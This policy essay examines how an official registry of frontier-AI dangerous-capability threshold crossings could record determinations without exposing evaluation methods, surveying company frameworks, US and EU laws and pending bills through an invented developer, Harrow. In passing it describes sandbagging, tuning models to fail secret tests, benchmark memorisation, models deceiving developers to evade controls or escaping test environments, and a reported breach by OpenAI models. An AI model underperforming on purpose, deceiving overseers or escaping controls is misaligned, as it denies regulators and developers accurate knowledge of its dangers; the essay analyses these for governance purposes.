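# Registries of dangerous-capability threshold crossings: what to record without exposing evaluation methods

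## What a threshold crossing is and what a registry of crossings is for

A registry of dangerous-capability threshold crossings would be an official record of which AI models have reached a stated level of dangerous ability, and in which general area. It would cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Laws often define them by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether these models can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. They compare the results with capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or a government requires further action. A threshold crossing is a determination that a model has reached a threshold, or that its developer must treat it as if it had. No law appears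 to create exactly such a registry, though several laws and bills from 2025 and 2026 contain parts of one. The design problem is to record a crossing without exposing the test behind it, because a published test loses much of its value.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of capability thresholds in 2023, and sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish protocols built on it. Twelve companies had done so by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of the twelve documents contain capability thresholds. Such a document, called a safety framework, sets out a developer's thresholds, its tests and the safeguards due at each level. Most of the frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research. Each of these general areas is called a capability category. GovAI, a research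 institute that studies AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these company documents.

### From a test to a crossing

A test leads to a crossing in five steps. In this invented example, a developer called Harrow has just trained a model, Harrow-3, and wants to know whether it is dangerous in the cyber category.

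Harrow's staff begin with a threat model, which is a description of a possible threat. In theirs, a criminal group with some money but no expert hackers uses the AI model to break into the control systems of several water companies.

They derive a threshold from the threat. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes doing this by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defining the threshold as the minimal set of capabilities that a model would need. Harrow's threshold, which includes no number, is the ability to find an unknown flaw in a well-defended industrial network and turn it into a working attack with nobody guiding the steps. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* similarly describes the company's highest cyber level as the ability to find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

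Harrow then tests the model. It builds forty imitation industrial networks, gives the model hacking tools and a time limit, and counts how often the model reaches the controls. The evaluation method consists of the tasks, prompts, tools, scoring rules, cut-off scores and expert judgements used to produce a test's result. Testers also try to draw out everything the model can do. Google DeepMind, for example, adds extra computing power and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), because others will probably build such systems around the model later.

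Harrow-3 reaches the controls in nine networks out of forty. The threshold doesn't say how many networks would mean a water company is in danger, so somebody has to judge what the result means. Harrow's staff look at which nine networks the model got into and ask outside specialists how closely the imitations resemble real plants. The specialists disagree. Harrow's safety committee concludes that testing cannot rule out that the model meets the threshold, so it decides to treat the model as if it did, which is called a precautionary designation.

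Harrow then adds safeguards. It tightens security to protect the model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model, from theft. It also blocks risky cyber requests from ordinary users and watches accounts for signs of an attack. The timing of safeguards depends on the level. In the passages that METR quotes, OpenAI requires them before deployment for a model at its "High" level, and during development for a model at its "Critical" level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lays out safeguards by stage: sealed-off environments during research, close monitoring once staff use the model, and protection against misuse at scale once the public does.

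### A judgement about ability

The committee's part in Harrow's story is typical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) admits that the company cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to be triggered before a model reaches the real threshold and may draw on test results, expert assessments and other information. The company concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". For the automation of AI research, it may also consider how much its own research has sped up, which is not a test of a model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI cited expert assessments alongside test results when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model then in development.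 METR found that xAI and Magic, unlike most other developers, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks.

A crossing also describes only what a model is able to do. Harrow-3 has not been used in an attack, and its crossing doesn't show how much danger remains once safeguards are in place. Google DeepMind assesses "inherent" risk, which is what the model could contribute to without mitigations, separately from "residual" risk, which is what remains with them. Its estimate of residual risk can account for how hard the safeguards are to get around, how many people will have access, and whether another company's public model can already do the same with weaker protection. Two models can therefore cross the same threshold but pose very different levels of danger, for example if one has filters and serves a few vetted customers while anyone can download the other.

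### Three developers' thresholds

Companies use different names for the levels. The table lists the names from the latest frameworks found for three leading developers. The oldest of these frameworks is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Developer and version | Capability categories | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Two levels: High and Critical |
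| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI; automated research | Four separate thresholds: non-novel chemical/biological weapons production; novel chemical/biological weapons production; misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated R&D in key domains |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN); cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning R&D and misalignment | Tracked Capability Levels: CBRN uplift; stealth and situational awareness. Critical Capability Levels: CBRN uplift 1; cyber uplift 1; harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory); machine-learning R&D acceleration 1 and automation 1 |

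"Uplift" is the extra help a model gives to someone attempting harm. A "misaligned" system is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. "Critical" has different meanings in the OpenAI and Google DeepMind rows. OpenAI uses it for the upper of two levels, reserved for a new kind of threat without ready precedent. Google DeepMind uses it for the main threshold in each category, with the Tracked levels below it for harm that is significant but less than severe.

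Developers' thresholds also cover different risks. Harrow-3 could be over a cyberattack threshold under OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's system, but none of Anthropic's four thresholds is for cyberattack. METR did list cyber operations among the threats covered by an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind has a provisional threshold for manipulation, while OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its framework. OpenAI also studies several other areas for which it does not yet track models, such as autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests).

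Thresholds that look alike may use different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice making a known biological weapon with what the tools available in 2021 could provide. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI.

Developers change their threshold definitions and the frameworks that contain them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two of the company's threshold definitions. OpenAI announced the same month that it was rewriting its framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

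### What kind of register this is

Each registry entry is a structured record of one threshold crossing and its later amendments. An entry can have two parts, a public record and a restricted record that only authorised officials can read. The full evidence behind the crossing, such as Harrow's forty networks and the logs of what the model did in them, belongs in a separate evaluation file, which the developer or tester keeps and opens to inspectors.

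Three other kinds of register are easy to confuse with this one. A register of developers lists companies, so Harrow would appear in it because of its business. A register of models lists products. China has one under rules from 2023, which require providers of generative AI services able to sway public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Harrow-3 could appear in a register like that regardless of its hacking ability. An incident database lists events, so Harrow-3 would appear in it if criminals used the model to shut down a water plant, or if the model broke out of its test environment.

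A registry of crossings would include Harrow-3 because of the committee's determination, even if no incident ever followed. In August 2026, OpenAI had to report an incident and evidence about a model's capabilities at once. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described how OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and separately described the preliminary evidence about Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra took no part in the breach. The breach belongs in an incident database, and the finding about Astra belongs in a registry of crossings.

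### The uses claimed for it

Most of the case for a registry comes from arguments for thresholds themselves or for public scrutiny of safety frameworks. The simplest of these arguments is early warning. Zhang and colleagues want China to include thresholds in the prevention and monitoring phases of its emergency-response system, arguing that repeated tests give a running indication of catastrophic risk. They compare their aim to building codes that prevent fires rather than to fire escapes. A threshold crossing can come months before an incident report, which is written only after something has gone wrong.

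Officials use the warning to prepare defences. If a water regulator learned that one model could break into industrial networks, it could press companies to repair their systems before the same ability appeared in a model with no safeguards. Developers already promise officials some help of this kind. Google DeepMind aims to inform government authorities when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", which excludes crossings that the company considers well mitigated. Anthropic plans to share recommendations for early detection with policymakers, but only for the most worrying routes to novel chemical and biological weapons.

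A registry might also help outsiders compare developers and hold them to their commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The researchers concluded that vague commitments made it hard to predict what a company would do, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its promises. They scored only documents, and they acknowledge that actual practice may differ. A safety framework is a set of conditional promises, and outsiders can't check whether a developer kept a promise unless they know its condition has been met. Once an entry shows that Harrow-3 crossed the cyber threshold on a given day, the safeguards in Harrow's framework are due from that day.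 But if Harrow promised only "appropriate" security, an enforcer would know the date and still have little basis for judging whether Harrow had complied.

Finally, a registry can provide a lasting public record. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between versions without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell sensible adaptation from retreat without a log of changes. A registry that stored the wording of the threshold in force on the day of each crossing would preserve part of the history of those changes.

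### The case against, and what a registry would add

One objection to a registry is that it would create paperwork for companies that already publish this information. Developers usually release a system card with a new frontier model, describing its tests, results and safeguards. Some go further. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has more than sixty pages on misalignment alone, and OpenAI told the public about its conclusion on Astra the day after reaching it.

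Another objection is that a list of crossings would mislead people. Harrow has an entry because it tested thoroughly and erred on the side of caution, but readers may well think its model is less safe than that of a rival that tested lightly and has no entry. Some developers might respond by wording their thresholds loosely or testing less. The list could also cause more alarm than the danger warrants, since a headline about an AI that can attack the water supply is unlikely to mention the model's strong safeguards.

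The objection that a registry would duplicate system cards is the weaker of the two. A system card covers one model and usually comes out with it, in whatever form the developer prefers. A crossing may happen long before release, or involve a model that the developer never releases. It may not even be tied to one model. According to Zinner (2026), in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met in November 2026 because of what it expected from future models. In a system card dated one day earlier, it had judged that its newest model did not meet the threshold. With a registry, every developer would answer the same few questions, each answer would carry the date of the determination, and officials would keep the answers so that a company could not quietly revise them. A registry would hold far less detail than a system card, and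 readers would still need the cards for the evidence.

The worry about misleading readers is harder to answer. An entry can state that a designation was precautionary and that safeguards are in place, which should make headlines less alarming. But readers may also assume that a rival is safer because it has no entry, when it has none because it barely tested. No wording of Harrow's entry can correct that impression. Correcting it would take a duty to test, or at least a record of which developers had tested and found no crossing.

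## What developers already report, and what pending bills would add

Developers of frontier models already send reports to several governments, and Congress is considering bills that would require more. Current reporting duties start when a developer releases a model, uses more than a set amount of computing power or discovers an incident. No law in force appears to start one when a developer decides that its model has crossed a capability threshold. Officials may still learn of a crossing through these reports, but they can learn of it months late, and the developer may describe it in other terms.

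Harrow's case shows how much it matters which event starts a reporting duty. Suppose its safety committee makes the precautionary designation on 2 March, staff then use Harrow-3 inside the company for six months, and Harrow releases it in the United States and Europe on 1 September. Suppose also that Harrow is large enough for every law and bill below to apply. The relevant details of each are which event starts the duty, what Harrow must report, to whom, and by when.

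### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers choose their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and must explain in a published safety framework how they define and assess them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

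SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Harrow would publish its report by 1 September, six months after the committee's decision. The crossing should appear in the results, because Harrow's framework measures models against thresholds, but the law doesn't require the report to name the threshold or give the date of the decision. If Harrow never released the model, it wouldn't have to publish a transparency report.

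Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate in writing. Harrow would owe at least one summary between March and September, but it might not mention the crossing. Harrow's threat model concerns outside criminals who use the model against water companies, whereas a risk from internal use would be, for example, that the model attacks systems while Harrow's own engineers are running it. Harrow could therefore fairly leave the cyber finding out of the summary.

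SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes and thefts of model weights that lead to death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke deception. Nine successful break-ins on imitation networks would not qualify as an incident. For each incident, the developer reports the date, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

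Amendments in 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, close to California's law. The main difference for reporting is a shorter deadline. A developer must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. This deadline does not affect Harrow's crossing, since there is no incident to report.

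Illinois now has its own frontier law, SB 315, as two other states do. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts that the legislature had passed it by the time two members of Congress released a federal draft in June 2026.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a registry in form, because it provides for a public list of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those with high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The European Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

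A developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once its model meets the condition or the developer knows that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets before they begin training, so the notice can be due before there is a model to test. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The developer may also argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission must publish the list and keep it up to date.

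Harrow would therefore have sent its notice well before 2 March, and the committee's decision would not require another. Harrow-3 would be on the list even if it had broken into none of the forty networks. The list shows that a model is among the most capable, but not whether it can attack a water company.

Developers give officials a fuller account under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary and offers companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. By the time signatories put a model on the European market, they give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They may take up to 15 more business days if they are acting in good faith and supply an interim report on time.

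The Model Report covers at least four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The developer describes its evaluations and their results, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, using risk tiers from its own framework that are defined largely by what a model can do. Officials reading Harrow's report should therefore be able to tell that Harrow-3 has reached a cyber tier. They would normally learn this around 1 September, as in California, but with far more evidence.

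The Code also covers capabilities that a developer discovers after release. A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its case for acceptable risk, and must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of completing it. If Harrow found in November that a new set of tools let the model into thirty networks instead of nine, it would probably have to update the report, though it might not if its safeguards were strong enough for the original case to hold. A weakened safety case triggers the update, and either it or a threshold crossing can occur without the other.

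The Act separately requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code sets deadlines of 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harms.

### Two American executive orders

For a little over a year, the US government required developers to report test results whether or not a model had crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, to require continuing reports to the Department of Commerce. The requirement applied to companies developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data). They had to describe their training plans,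 how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. The tests covered subjects including help with biological weapons and the discovery of software flaws.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed to collect this information every quarter, but it never completed the rule. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Under this system, officials would have seen low scores as well as high ones and judged the results themselves. They could have distinguished a developer that tested and found little from one that barely tested, which they could not do with a registry containing only crossings.

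Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the government decide which models have reached a given level of ability and imposes no reporting duty on developers. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials.

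Developers take part through a voluntary framework. While Harrow-3 is still under development, Harrow could ask the government whether it is a covered frontier model. If it is, Harrow could give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order doesn't specify what a report should contain or set a deadline for coming forward. It also expressly rules out using this section of the order to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

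Of the measures now in effect, the NSA's determination most resembles an official threshold crossing. It covers a model's capabilities in one category, and its threshold is the same for every developer, unlike the companies' own thresholds. The benchmark is classified, which also protects the evaluation method. But the order covers only cyber capabilities and does not provide for publishing the names of designated models. It allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

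The Congressional Research Service warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow, and notes that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model. Participation may have become less voluntary in practice. The same analysis says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. By December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) was describing a bill that requires government approval before release as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already did. If that is right, officials learn about many crossings before the public does, through a process with no reporting rules.

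### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would directly cover some threshold crossings because it applies to capabilities as well as incidents. A developer would have to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that "reportable activity" had occurred in connection with a covered model. The Secretary could require an earlier report, and would have to do so if there were an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

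Three of the reportable items describe what a model can do:

- Cyber: capabilities that could materially enable or speed up attacks on important software, widely used digital infrastructure, industrial systems or critical infrastructure.
- Weapons: capabilities that could materially help people develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, if those people would otherwise lack the ability.
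- AI research: evidence that a model, "when unprompted", has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate the development of advanced AI.

Cyber and weapons capabilities qualify only if their scale, speed or sophistication could pose serious risks to national security or public safety. AI research qualifies only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that the development could have serious implications for either. The remaining items cover events, such as the theft of model weights, attempts by a model to evade human control, and near misses that avoided harm only by luck. The Secretary could add other items by regulation.

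Harrow's committee decided on 2 March, so its report would be due by 9 March, almost six months before release. The bill has no provision delaying the duty to report until a model is on sale. Harrow's lawyers might argue that it owes no report, because the committee found only that it could not rule out the dangerous ability, which falls short of a reasonable belief. Commerce could answer that the bill covers capabilities that "could" materially enable attacks, and that a model which broke into nine industrial networks plainly has some. The bill doesn't mention precautionary designations, so regulations or a court would have to settle whether they trigger the duty.

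A strict reading of "unprompted" in the AI research item would exclude most tests of whether a model can do research, because developers normally give the model instructions in those tests. The item also requires evidence of an ability the model has already demonstrated. Anthropic's November 2026 declaration that it had met its AI research threshold might well not qualify, because it rested on what the company expected from future models.

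The duty applies only to models that the Secretary has designated through regulations that set "capability or other thresholds" and are due within 180 days of enactment. If the regulations covered every model above a certain amount of computing power, Harrow-3 would be covered as soon as it existed. If officials had to designate models one by one, they would first need to learn about Harrow-3 from another source. The bill also does not require testing, and a developer that never looks for a capability is unlikely to form a belief about it.

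A report would describe the capability and give the date, or approximate period, when the developer discovered it. It would also cover any known implications for national security or public safety, and causes or context such as a safeguard failure. Developers would report what they knew at the time, then send supplemental reports as they learned more, including about the steps they were taking to reduce the risk. The bill doesn't ask for the name of the developer's threshold or the version of its framework. Harrow might find it hard to write the "detailed description" the bill asks for without describing its forty networks. The reports would be exempt from public disclosure, and governments could not generally use them to regulate the developer.

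The Secretary would in turn inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. Reports of an imminent or ongoing risk would have to reach them within 48 hours. The bill also sets a 30-day limit, but its cross-reference appears to cover only supplemental reports. Under a literal reading, Congress might not hear about a first report of a dangerous capability that posed no immediate risk, though the drafters may have meant the limit to cover all reports.

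The text is dated 23 June 2026, and its spaces for a bill number and a committee are blank. It has not become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again.

### The FRONTIER Act

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would make California's reporting system national, with reports going to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

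The bill would create an official public list of companies, not of threshold crossings. A large frontier developer would have to file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. The statement would give the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, and the company would renew it every year, or sooner if the details changed. The Under Secretary would publish the names of developers that had filed. Harrow would be on the list before it had trained Harrow-3, and its entry would stay the same after 2 March.

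Any frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report about a new or substantially modified model before or when it deployed the model. The report would have to include each assessment of catastrophic risk under the developer's framework and the results. The framework must identify the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model has a capability that could pose such a risk. A developer would therefore find it hard to honestly leave out a threshold crossing by a released model, and the bill bans knowingly false or misleading statements in these reports. Developers could still redact some material for reasons such as security.

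An exception could get the report to officials sooner. If Harrow gave the model to a few customers in June under confidentiality terms, for security or national security reasons, it could delay publication until a wider release, but it would have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the time those customers received the model. Harrow wouldn't have to report letting outsiders use the model mainly to evaluate it, because that doesn't count as deployment.

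Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use at least every three months. They could follow another reasonable schedule only if the Under Secretary agreed, whereas a developer in California only has to communicate its choice. As in California, this requirement has a weakness in Harrow's case, because a summary about internal use need not include a danger from outside criminals.

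Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is broader than California's because it includes the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt, but it still excludes a dangerous capability discovered in a test.

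For the very largest developers, the bill's closest equivalent to a crossing trigger is in its rules for licensed outside assessors. An assessor would have seven days to report if "emergent model capabilities" or other new information meant that its earlier finding of acceptable risk mitigation no longer held. As with updates under the European Code, a report would be required only when safeguards no longer suffice, so if Harrow's filters and account monitoring were good enough, its assessor would not have to report the crossing.

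### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan later split into 11 bills. In September, Obernolte hoped that a committee would hold a hearing on the safety provisions in November and that the full House would vote on a combined bill in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

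The July version of Trahan's proposal would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The section-by-section outline she released on 19 November would instead preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. The full text was still not public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

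The revision would also broaden the duty to report safety incidents and add disclosure and audit rules on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their successors with few people involved. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes these details to Politico, which also reported that Obernolte had not yet signed on to the changes. A disclosure duty for self-improvement could cover some crossings in the AI research category, depending on whether it began when a model became able to do the work or only when a company put it to use. Because the revision would leave stronger state laws in force, Harrow might have to describe the same crossing to Commerce, California and New York in different words and on different dates.

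On the same day as Trahan's outline, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs published a competing one, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). By early December, the three sponsors had turned it into a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act. Sen. Adam Schiff introduced another competing proposal, the MONITOR Act, the same week. Hashim and colleagues write that both bills and the revised FRONTIER Act would have a new regulator in Commerce set up evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR goes furthest and would require approval before any advanced model is released. The regulator could then learn of a crossing from its own review and would depend less on the developer's report.

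By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Moran introduced with Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, on 23 July, would leave out most threshold crossings. Companies would report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown. However, the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve a system that the company offers to others. Most crossings come to light during such testing. The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, also began in a test, with an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

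Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed. The table gives the July text of the FRONTIER Act. Of these measures, only Moran's bill would make a dangerous capability reportable in its own right, and it uses its own descriptions of danger instead of the developers' thresholds.

| Measure and status | Event that starts the duty | What the developer reports | Recipient | Deadline | Duty to report a crossing as such? |
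|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force: transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Public | By release | No, though the results may reveal it |
| California SB 53: internal-use summary | Regular schedule | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | No |
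| California SB 53: incident report | Critical safety incident | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | No |
| New York RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027: incident report | Reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | Account of the incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |
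| EU AI Act, in force: notification | Model meets, or will meet, the systemic-risk condition, usually through computing power | Information showing that it meets the condition | European Commission, which must publish a list of models | Two weeks | No |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary: Model Report | Placing a model on the EU market | Evaluations, results and the case for acceptable risk | AI Office | By market placement; up to 15 business days later with an interim report | No, though the report should reveal it |
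| Executive Order 14110, rescinded January 2025 | Developing, or intending to develop, a model above a computing threshold | Training plans, security measures and red-team results | Department of Commerce | Continuing; Commerce proposed quarterly reports | No, but it required test results |
| Executive Order 14409, in effect | None; developers may volunteer | No fixed contents; access to covered models | Federal government | No reporting deadline; access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | No; the NSA Director makes a separate cyber determination |
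| AI Incident Reporting Act, pending | Knowledge or reasonable belief that a covered model has a listed capability, or that a listed event has occurred | Description, date of discovery, context and implications | Secretary of Commerce | Seven days, or sooner if the Secretary requires | Yes, if the capability fits the bill's own description |
| FRONTIER Act, pending: transparency report | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Public; Under Secretary first for some confidential deployments | By deployment | No, though the results should reveal it |
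| FRONTIER Act: internal-use summary | Regular schedule | Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Under Secretary | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | No |
| FRONTIER Act: incident report | Reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | Date, reason it qualifies, any link to internal use | Under Secretary; law enforcement if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | No |
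| AI Kill Switch Act, pending | Covered incident outside structured testing | Account of the incident | Department of Homeland Security | 15 days | No |

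## What each disclosed fact gives away about a test

A registry entry for Harrow-3 could contain only the word "cyber", or it could describe all forty imitation networks. Each added fact helps officials understand the danger but also reveals more about the test. The damage from revealing it depends on why the test is secret and who reads the entry.

### Four reasons for secrecy

AI models learn from text, much of it from the web, so a test posted online can end up in the next model's training data. That model may then pass because it has already seen the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a clear case involving SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, each with the fix that a human programmer originally wrote. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem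 over 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. All three, which included models from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some of the 500. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from only the problem's identification number. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the test.

Developers can also deliberately tune a model to score low on a dangerous-capability evaluation, since a low score can spare them expensive safeguards. If Harrow knew that a government test used imitation water companies, it could train Harrow-3 to fail against water companies while leaving it able to break into electricity substations. It could also make several versions of the model and submit the one that happened to score lowest.

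Some test material is dangerous in itself. A biology question about a failed laboratory step may come with a marking guide that teaches any reader how to fix it. A hacking test may contain working attacks on software that companies still use. The test can also show what its makers don't know how to look for. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, says the reason for classifying the government's cyber benchmark is to keep adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

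The last reason is commercial. Good tests are expensive, and whoever pays for one may want to control it. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test from the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns those problems, and Epoch can't share the questions and answers with others without OpenAI's written permission. Harrow might also want to control the software it wrote to draw out Harrow-3's hacking ability, since a rival could use it to build a better product.

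These reasons require secrecy from different people. To keep a test out of training data, Harrow only has to keep it off the web and out of its own training sets, so it could safely show its networks to an official. Secrecy prevents tuning only if the developer can't see the test. Trade secrets must be kept from rivals, and hazardous material from almost everyone. Some reasons also last longer than others. Once a tester retires a set of questions, nobody gains by training on them or tuning to them, so the tester could publish them all. A recipe for a working attack may still be dangerous years later.

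### A developer's test and a government's test

Harrow built its forty test networks itself, so it would learn nothing new from a public entry recording that Harrow-3 crossed the cyber threshold. The only risk is what rivals, attackers and other outsiders might learn. Withholding details from the entry also can't stop Harrow from tuning its model to its own test.

A government test must keep its questions secret from developers, and each result a developer receives is a clue to those questions. The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is a test of this kind. Hickok expects that participating companies will learn their own models' scores but the public won't, and perhaps neither will developers' staff who lack security clearance. If she is right, the government will give scores to the companies with the most to gain from studying them.

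Most FrontierMath problems are hidden from the public, but OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it gets only the problems. Epoch held back those solutions so that it could test all developers' models, including OpenAI's, against answers that no developer had. Readers who saw an OpenAI model's score labeled "private" could easily miss that OpenAI had most of the answers.

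### Ranking the facts

The table ranks the facts an entry might contain, from least to most revealing. Harrow never set a numerical cut-off, so the one here is invented.

| Fact | Harrow's example | What outsiders learn about a developer's test | What a developer learns about a government's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crossing occurred | Harrow-3 crossed a threshold | Almost nothing | Its model landed above a cut-off |
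| Capability category | Cyber | Almost nothing, since safety frameworks already list categories | Which test gave the result |
| Level | The lower of two cyber levels | Roughly how capable the model is | Which two cut-offs its result lies between |
| Score | 9 networks out of 40 | The number of tasks and how hard this model found them | Whether a small change to the model moved the result |
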